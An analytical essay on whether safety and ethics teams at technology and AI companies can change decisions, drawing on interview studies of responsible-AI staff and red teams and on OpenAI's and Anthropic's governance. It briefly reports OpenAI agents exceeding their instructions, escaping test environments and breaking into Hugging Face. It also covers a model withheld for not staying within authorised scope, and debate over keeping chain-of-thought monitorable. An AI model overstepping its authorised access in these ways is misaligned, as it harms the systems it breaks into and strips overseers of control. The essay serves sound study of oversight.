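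When a review isn't required, raising an objection is an individual's choice, and that person can suffer for it. The researchers found that this risk was especially damaging for staff from marginalised backgrounds. Because they have more to lose, they need a better chance of success before an objection is worth making.

Some companies had a more formal process, in which the product team filled in an impact assessment early on and the ethics team reviewed it. If the product had a sensitive use, such as advising on bail, and might treat some groups unfairly, the ethics team stayed involved until the end. Ali favours this approach because ethics staff no longer have to persuade each product team to take part. According to Stanford HAI, she also warned that a team might tick off the steps it was willing to take and skip those that needed real thought.

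Later research supports some of these findings more than others. Papers from 2024 and 2025 reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* still describe unreasonable deadlines and product development taking priority. The review also found that specialist posts are often insecure. It doesn't list reorganisations among the main barriers, so the finding about them relies more heavily on the 2023 interviews.

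### Red teams told to go easy

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. They came from technology companies, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. They mostly looked for harmful content, such as religious bias or false information. At many organisations a "blue team" defends the system against the red team's attacks.

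Eleven participants said testing began after the software had been built, and four said it began just before release. Late testing changes which findings a sensible manager will act on. Suppose a fault left in the product would cost the firm 10 on average, and fixing it would cost 2 at the design stage but 20 once the product is finished. A manager who cares only about the firm's costs will fix the fault at the design stage but leave it in the finished product, even though the red team's evidence is equally good at both stages. If users bear most of the harm, she may leave it even when fixing it would be better overall.

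Managers also interfered with the testing itself. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another team broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. Its managers at first thought the team's invented disaster reports might make good publicity, but when they understood how serious the flaw was, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Unlike rejecting a finding, stopping the tests prevents the team from making new ones.

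The way organisations divided the work limited what testers could find. At one social media company, four people monitored an AI system that wrote comments, and each had a separate list of keywords. Their discussions didn't go beyond the lists. A comment that humiliated somebody without using a listed word could have passed all four. An expert who tested a government chatbot had to check whether it would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on his list.

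Red teams were also small and junior. On one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Junior testers can find a serious flaw but may have trouble convincing a senior engineer that the design is at fault. One university researcher added that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the faults those colleagues expect. Working closely with developers can help a safety team hear about problems, but it may also make the team's tests less inventive.

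An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst. But a company testing a therapy chatbot arranged for counsellors to help any test user who showed signs of distress. Each example comes from a single account, and it may have been easier to act when the person at risk was already talking to the company.

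China's regulations and labour market differ from America's, so Ren and colleagues can't show how common such pressure is elsewhere. Still, ethics staff in the earlier study also complained that product teams consulted them too late. The same complaint in China makes a cause specific to American companies less likely.

### What product teams might say

Nearly all these accounts come from people who do the specialist work. Ali and colleagues interviewed only four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. The 2019 interviews included six product managers, but the researchers had recruited them because their jobs involved responsible AI.

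A product manager who refused a delay might remember it differently. She might say that the specialist couldn't tell her how much bias was too much, or asked for three weeks without knowing whether the fix would work. She might also point to several earlier recommendations that her team carried out without argument, which the specialist had forgotten because they caused no trouble.

More than 100 of the papers in the 2026 review report that responsible AI policies, guidelines and tools are often too abstract to apply to real products. Staff with a background in ethics, law or design often struggled to turn principles into instructions that engineers could follow. Engineers may ignore such advice because they don't know how to apply it.

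In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people at one large technology company, including product managers, data scientists and engineers, about how AI products serve disabled people. These staff described missing data, conflicting guidelines and difficulty sorting out problems that involved both accessibility and responsible AI.

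One research engineer found that an early model showed too many people in wheelchairs or with cerebral palsy when it depicted disability. He traced this to particular training data, but said changing it was complicated and he had never tried. A colleague waiting for the correction might well have blamed the company's priorities. The six researchers worked for the same company as their participants, which gave them good access but may have made some participants more guarded.

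### What interviews can and cannot establish

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers 161 papers, of which 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Researchers can learn from interviews how a refusal happened and what the person asking was afraid of, but they can't reliably learn how often firms refuse, because the people who agree to talk may be unusual.

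Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get 25 interviews. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 50 of 150 people had seen a serious request refused. If 30% of those 50 agreed to talk but only 10% of the other 100 did, there would be 25 interviews, and 60% of them would describe a refusal, even though only 33% of the people contacted had seen one.

The error can also go the other way. Many people declined to take part because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and those with the worst stories may have had the most to fear from telling them. If 10% of the 50 and 20% of the rest had agreed, there would again be 25 interviews, but only 20% would describe a refusal.

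Adding more papers doesn't necessarily remove such errors. Researchers often find participants by asking earlier ones for names, so they may keep recruiting from the same circles. The samples are also heavily Western. By one count in the review, 130 of the 161 papers included participants from the United States, though the review elsewhere gives the American share as 38%. Only nine included anyone from Asia.

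The shortage of time was still probably real, since different researchers heard about it from engineers, designers and policy staff over six years. It is much less certain how many worthwhile findings were lost as a result.

A large company could learn more by experiment. It could randomly choose 20 of 40 planned products for an ethics review at the design stage and give the rest the usual review before launch. Outside experts who didn't know which products were in which group could rate how serious each recommendation was. The company would then count how many of the serious recommendations its engineers carried out, and check a year later whether the changes were still in place.

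### Whether the findings apply to catastrophic risk

Most of the papers in the review concern older systems that make predictions, such as which loan applicants will repay. Teams that work on catastrophic risk instead test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into important computer networks. The reviewers say it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies that build the most advanced models, and they want researchers to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind directly.

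Some obstacles may be smaller for a catastrophic-risk team than for a fairness team. People still disagree about what fairness means and how to measure it, whereas an evaluator can report that a model broke into a practice network in 3 of 20 attempts. A safety framework may also specify in advance which result should stop a launch. Executives may listen more closely to a warning about a disaster that could destroy the company.

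Other obstacles may be larger. A fairness team can often point to people a product has already treated badly, and in 2019 companies most often acted because they feared press coverage. Journalists can't interview victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The evaluator's 3 break-ins are easy to count, but estimating how many real attacks they would lead to is much harder.

Lack of time before a launch and dependence on other departments are the findings most likely to apply to safety teams at AI developers, because they result from how companies schedule and divide their work. Outside evaluators, who test for dangerous abilities, described a similar problem to Axios, saying they sometimes get only days with a model. The shortage of official roles in 2019 is less relevant to a developer that already employs a full-time safety team.

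The red-teaming interviews are the closest comparison because those testers attacked generative models, but the testers were mostly looking for offensive or false content. A manager who tells testers to be lenient about a chatbot's language might react differently if they showed that it could shut down a hospital's computers. Postponing the launch might also be far more expensive.

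## OpenAI's safety teams under a foundation and a board committee

OpenAI employs people to work on catastrophic risk, and a committee of its directors can stop a release. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the company paused the training of its most advanced models, withheld a new model and dismissed three safety researchers. Those decisions let readers compare OpenAI's formal structure with what it did under pressure.

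### Who can stop a release

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation formally controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI made commitments to them. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the central commitment is that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations.

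The agreements also rely on the Safety and Security Committee, whose four members can halt the release of a model they find unsafe. Its chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the foundation's board but not on the corporation's, though he may attend all the corporation's board meetings and see the safety information it receives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Kolter's expertise gives the committee an advantage that most of the bank risk committees in Ellul and Yerramilli's study lacked.

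Kolter said the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. But OpenAI has now made promises about those powers to two state governments, so they would be harder to withdraw quietly. He said they include the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which sounds weaker than a right to halt releases. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

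Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Without its own staff, it would depend on OpenAI's employees to tell it which launches to worry about.

Those employees report through a Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board committee oversees those decisions. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires such safeguards during development.

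The Safety Advisory Group therefore has no power to decide on launches. If the leadership approved a launch that the group opposed, the committee could still intervene, provided it heard about the disagreement in time. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the group's chair serves for one year, a term that OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh views. A chair with a short term may also expect to work again soon for the people whose launches she is judging. The framework doesn't name the group's members.

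### When the board dismissed the chief executive

The non-profit's directors had already found that a formal power may have little practical effect. They dismissed Altman in November 2023, and later reporting suggested they thought he had misled them, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Some 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned.

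The directors had the right to remove Altman but lacked the support of the employees who would have had to work for his successor. Employees might also resist a committee that halted the release of a model they were proud of, though losing one release would threaten them much less than losing their chief executive.

Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that Altman's allies have since filled the board. Allies might be slower to oppose him, but if they did, his supporters among the staff might take their opposition more seriously than they took his dismissal in 2023.

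### Superalignment and the missing computers

In mid-2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could safely build AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. Researchers need this to run experiments on models, so the promise supported making findings, the first step toward change.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said his team had been "struggling for compute" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his resignation on 17 May. OpenAI closed the team the same day and said it would integrate the group more deeply across its research.

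According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found that Superalignment received only about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. That would be between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised 20%. The shortfall would be smaller if the promise covered only the computers the company owned on the day of the announcement, because AI developers buy computers quickly. If a company quadrupled its stock after such a promise, a fifth of the original machines would be 5% of the new total, which is still well above 1–2%.

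The promise entitled the team to computing power that other people controlled, so its researchers could still be left waiting for machines to run their experiments. Leike had a very clear mandate and evidently pressed his case with the people who set priorities. His pessimism is therefore much better founded than that of an employee who has never asked.

After the closure, the researchers could also no longer complain as a team about its allocation. Once OpenAI had spread them across other projects, outsiders could no longer compare what the team received with what the company had promised it.

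### Preparedness and its successive heads

OpenAI started a second team, Preparedness, in late 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models, including their potential to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2024 the company moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, then stepped down in the spring of 2025 to become what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI did not publicly announce either departure, according to Obsolete.

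A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If this one anonymous opinion is right, Mądry's influence was personal, and his successor inherited the mandate without it. Candela's move may have had nothing to do with the team's influence, since he described it as a return to hands-on work after years in management.

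By April 2025, according to a spokesperson, several teams shared the preparedness work. Employees can't point out that the company is breaking a promise if they don't know what it promised, and another former employee wrote that safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the work by subject, so the disagreement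 is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

Dividing the work may bring specialists closer to the engineers who train the models. But each leader may judge only one danger, leaving nobody to assess the combined risk. If three leaders each accept a model with an independent 5% chance of a serious danger in their own field, the chance of at least one serious danger is about 14%. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could assess the combined risk, but they would need each leader to report doubts that fell below the threshold for action.

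### The man who wrote the safety reports

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 major OpenAI launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and published an essay in the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the essay at length, he was also the lead writer of the report on OpenAI's Astra model.

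Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. He objected to its reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds much more capable models.

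As far as Robinson knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had experience making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors. Giving the existing safety staff more power wouldn't fix this lack of expertise. Hiring people with such experience would be relatively cheap, so it would be informative to see whether OpenAI does so now that he has pointed out the gap.

His main explanation was the company's culture, which he thought began from an "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. His view carries some weight because he had written many of the rules himself. A framework that requires a test before launch can't specify how hard an engineer should look for faults when the results seem fine and the launch is days away.

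Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but thought this next to impossible because the company was moving so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. His long service and senior role make his view of what he could change more credible than most, but it doesn't settle what the leadership would have conceded. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". So Robinson had at least one potential ally inside, although it is easier to agree with someone who has left than to help him delay a launch.

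An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon disagreed, calling iterative deployment "a massive success" and arguing that if scaling up further has become too dangerous, people found that out because models were released. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

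### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. All three had wanted to keep a model's *chain of thought* readable. This is the written reasoning many models produce before they answer, and investigators use it to find out why a model misbehaved. Staff at some AI developers had been discussing models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning.

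Balesni got a long way toward turning a finding into a change. He and some colleagues wrote a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI later said it agreed that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, itself included, but agreeing with that aim is much easier than giving up a promising design.

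The three reported being given different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluators who examined the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. He wrote that a manager told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was that he had raised safety concerns.

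Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She explains in Financial Express that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that she later asked the IT department to remove that access. It was still in place, she says, when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, and she told the executive immediately.

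OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns, and its research leaders wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They didn't say what the information was or who had received it.

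The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had investigated a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had published a story claiming that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, was the source. They asked to see employees' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of the three had set messages to disappear. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI leaders cited this as a reason for dismissing them. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved Signal but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

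Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sending it. The spokeswoman also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. That makes it harder to understand the reason Wang says she was given.

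Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that the three reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak, differed from one another, and were given in simultaneous meetings. The leak inquiry explains the timing, but it doesn't show that any of the three people leaked anything. An employer can also have two motives. A manager who sincerely suspects a leak may be quicker to believe a colleague is guilty if that colleague has spent the summer objecting to his plans.

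Investigators also questioned other employees, and comparing their cases would help show whether OpenAI retaliated. Retaliation would look more likely if some of them had sent similar messages but had never campaigned about monitoring, and kept their jobs. OpenAI's account would look stronger if other outspoken critics had followed the rules and stayed. The company could ask an independent reviewer to compare the cases without publishing names.

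OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs from competitors, and an employee who passes them on breaks a duty even if her motives are good. The company had also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In both cases, employees and the company disagreed about what counted as secret. Korbak now wants developers to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would also protect the company, because it could show which rule an employee had broken.

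The effect on other employees doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. In the earlier model, an evaluator who valued success at 100 and expected to lose 10 by speaking needed a 10% chance of success. If she now sees a 5% chance of dismissal, which she counts as a loss of 300, her expected loss rises to 25 and she needs a 25% chance. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He is a party to the dispute, but employees who can't learn what their colleagues did wrong can't easily avoid doing the same.

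The three also sent a letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, asking OpenAI to work with outside safety organisations and keep its models monitorable. The letter reached people with the power to act, but the three had already lost their jobs. OpenAI's research leaders publicly replied that they were finalising contracts with outside assessors, as the company had already promised.

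### What OpenAI stopped

During the two months before the dismissals, OpenAI had repeatedly slowed its own work.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed development of Astra and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules | Its tests couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold | The Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra |
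| Late September | Paused training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions |
| 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't stay reliably within what users had authorised |

The August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards imposed significant costs and delays on OpenAI's research. The expanded monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covered.

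One of the new rules gives staff the power to pause an activity that triggers a serious alert. An automated system monitors what models do with tools during training and tests, and sends these alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Unlike NASA's engineers before the loss of Columbia, they don't have to prove that there is a danger.

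This right covers training and testing rather than launches. The research team shares the responsibility, and a pause might stop its own experiment. An observer would want to know how many serious alerts led to a pause and how many the teams declared false just before the deadline.

In deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had to weigh two qualities that customers want against each other. Jain told CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that a model should stay within its instructions but shouldn't give up when a task becomes difficult. The new model was better than its predecessors at persisting but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope. OpenAI therefore held it back, at least for a time, even though it had improved in a way users would have noticed.

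### Who made the decisions

OpenAI's decision to slow Astra is the best evidence that safety staff could change what the company did. OpenAI's evaluations produced a worrying but uncertain result, and the framework had already set out the required response. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so the finding didn't come from that investigation. OpenAI's leaders treated a possible danger as enough reason to slow development, unlike the product director in the invented case.

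There is similar evidence for the withheld release. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributes the decision to concerns researchers had raised. Plausibly, researchers found the fault, Jain took it up and the leadership agreed. But Jain, the head of safety, is also part of management, so a public statement from Jain doesn't show whether anyone overruled anyone else.

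Management had the formal power, and Altman announced the August pause himself. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), he wrote that the company had always said it would act if models' abilities outstripped the work on safety. Under the framework, the leadership could have rejected a recommendation to slow down. It isn't public whether the Safety Advisory Group made one, or how often the leadership has rejected others.

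The committee's role in the pauses is even harder to judge. It may have demanded one of them, approved them all, or heard about them afterwards. Executives may also have held back a model because they expected the committee to reject it.

Outside pressure probably mattered as well. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a New York Times report that staff had raised worries about security and monitoring with executives before some of the agents escaped from their test environments. Much of what OpenAI tightened in August was security and monitoring. If these were the same concerns, executives with the power to act had heard them but did not fully accept them until there was a public incident. The executives might reply that they had already begun the work and the incident only sped it up.

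By late September several heads of AI companies, including Altman, were calling for slower development. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, was publicly criticising the warnings, so not everyone with influence over OpenAI wanted it to slow down.

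An incident can also make managers accept a finding they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a delay costs a company 5, and its evaluators see a 10% chance that a model will cause a public scandal. Before the public is paying attention, a scandal would cost the company 30, so launching has an expected cost of 3 and the manager launches. After a widely reported break-in, a scandal would cost 100, so the expected cost rises to 10 and she delays. The evaluators' work is the same in both cases and identifies which model to delay, but she acts on it only once public attention has made a scandal more expensive.

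If this is what happened at OpenAI, the safety teams' capacity to act could shrink as memories of the summer fade. A similar finding in a quiet year would be a better test of that capacity. Still, in 2026 OpenAI gave up at least two weeks of important training and a planned release for safety, more than it was previously known to have given up. There is no record of it making a comparable sacrifice for Superalignment, which couldn't get the computers it had been promised.

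The safety teams' influence over restarting training is less clear than their influence over stopping it. In September OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but did not say who had to be confident. It also plans to update the Preparedness Framework, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. The new version could require the safety teams' agreement before a paused run restarts. It could also move the threshold that led the company to slow Astra, though California's law would require OpenAI to publish and justify a substantial change.

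## Anthropic's safety teams under a trust and its founders

Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the month he left OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders had also come from OpenAI, and they gave their company a structure meant to protect safety work from commercial pressure. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

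Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can refuse when the company's mission and its commercial interests conflict. The prospectus Anthropic had to file before selling shares partly answers that question by setting out who votes on what. It gives much less information about what happens when an evaluator on one of the company's safety teams finds something alarming.

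### How Anthropic divides votes and board seats

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors may balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). This legal form doesn't specify how much profit to give up.

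*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of shares. Only classes A and N carry a financial stake.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of votes on general shareholder matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of those votes, from a single share |
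| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board, from a single share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No general votes |

The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, so four founders who agree can settle most shareholder questions. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share isn't diluted when more stock is sold, but it lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

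The trust's majority on the board is less secure than the table suggests. A draft of the prospectus had the trust electing four of seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Holders of Class F and Class A shares would elect chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, and one other director. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust can freely choose only three directors. It nominates a fourth, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director, and HeadTopics expects the founders to control the committee.

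Without the committee's consent, then, the trust can be sure of only three votes out of seven. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that a Nasdaq exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder makes this possible. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, which has therefore made it easier for a founder to help limit that power.

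### What the trustees can do

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's prospectus. The trust can't stop a release either. Anthropic has described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, but its prospectus says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

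Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic thinks a new model is too dangerous to release, and the chief executive disagrees. If the trustees hear about it and side with her, they can advise him to wait. If he refuses, they can replace the three directors they choose freely, but the new directors would need a fourth vote for the board to order a delay or dismiss him. This could easily take longer than the days or weeks left before a launch. The trust is better suited to changing the company's behavior over several years, by choosing directors who will appoint a different sort of chief executive.

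The trustees are well placed to be independent because they own no shares in Anthropic, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explains. But independence doesn't give them the knowledge to judge a technical finding. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research organisation. By October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

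Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks suggests that this lack of expertise could matter, but the trust may be able to make up for it. *The Filing*, published by thesythesis.ai, reports that the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

According to thezvi, the founders can also overrule the trustees if the employees support them. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most say. An earlier charter, quoted in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, seems to have given investors a much larger part in such decisions. One of its routes required 85% of the general votes.

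Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told HeadTopics that the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. In his article *Berkeley Law professor*, Gadinis (2026) argues that the company's mission "needs machinery". The machinery relevant to a safety team is mostly in the company's safety framework.

### Who approves the risk reports

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, named staff assess catastrophic risks, and the company links their assessments to decisions about developing and releasing models. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the resulting risk reports, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. The board and the trust then receive the reports and the reviewers' feedback.

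Sharing that feedback is a useful safeguard. In the invented case at the AI developer, the evaluators' worry about 3 break-ins in 20 attempts could have been reduced to one reassuring line before it reached the directors. A director who can read the reviewers' own comments might notice the difference, if the comments arrive before the launch and the director has time to read them.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of applying the policy. Co-founder Sam McCandlish held the post until October 2024, when another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over. A product manager would find it hard to ignore an officer of that rank, so an evaluator who convinces the officer has a powerful ally. But if a co-founder holds the post, both people who approve the reports also vote on the founders' share. An evaluator who disagrees with both of them has to go to the board.

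The board's safety and risk committee is the obvious place to take such a disagreement. The Standard lists Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell as its two members. Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed, runs the drug company Novartis. His industry tests products for years before selling them, so he should be used to specialists who want more time. Liddell is a former White House official. Neither man has the machine learning background that the chair of OpenAI's committee has.

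Staff can also report that the company is breaking its own policy. In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised them anonymous reporting through the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer. These promises are more useful to someone who has seen a required test skipped than to someone who thinks a launch is dangerous even though it follows every rule. The more the company leaves to judgement, the more often staff will be in the second position.

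### What happened to the promise to pause

When Anthropic published its policy in 2023, many people understood it as a promise to stop training more capable models if safeguards fell behind. itbb points out in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that the pause was only "implicit", and that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. But a longtime critic of the company says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

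An evaluator who believed this had good reason to feel powerful, because one well-supported finding could have stopped the company, but her confidence depended on a commitment that Anthropic could rewrite.

In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. Within a week, SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Version 3.0 went further, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing development over inadequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It now relies more on published plans for safety work and on the risk reports.

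Anthropic argues that a careful developer who stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 5% if Anthropic carries on, 2% if it pauses and stays ahead, and 10% if it pauses and a careless rival overtakes it. Pausing is then safer only if the chance of being overtaken is below 37.5%. A developer with a long lead could pause without raising the risk, but one whose rivals are weeks behind probably couldn't.

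The reasoning is coherent, but Anthropic, which wants to keep going, is estimating its own lead. itbb adds that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy. This is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because the valuation has risen so steadily that almost any change would have coincided with a higher one.

The new condition weakens safety teams even if the argument for it is right. They can measure what a model does, but they have no special knowledge of how far rivals are behind Anthropic. Executives can now accept a team's finding and still carry on if they judge the competition to be too close. Under the old policy, as staff understood it, the finding alone would have required them to stop. Since carrying on then no longer breaches the policy, an employee who objects has nothing to report through the non-compliance channel.

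### What Anthropic has given up for safety

In its prospectus, Anthropic lists products that it limited or never built. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities. It also chose not to develop image and video generators, which it says left more computing power for its research and safety priorities. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic called those generators "commercially attractive", so it gave up potential revenue. But the saved computing power also went to research that improves its other products. The limits on Mythos Preview are closer to what a safety team might ask for, since the company had a finished model and sold less of it than it could have.

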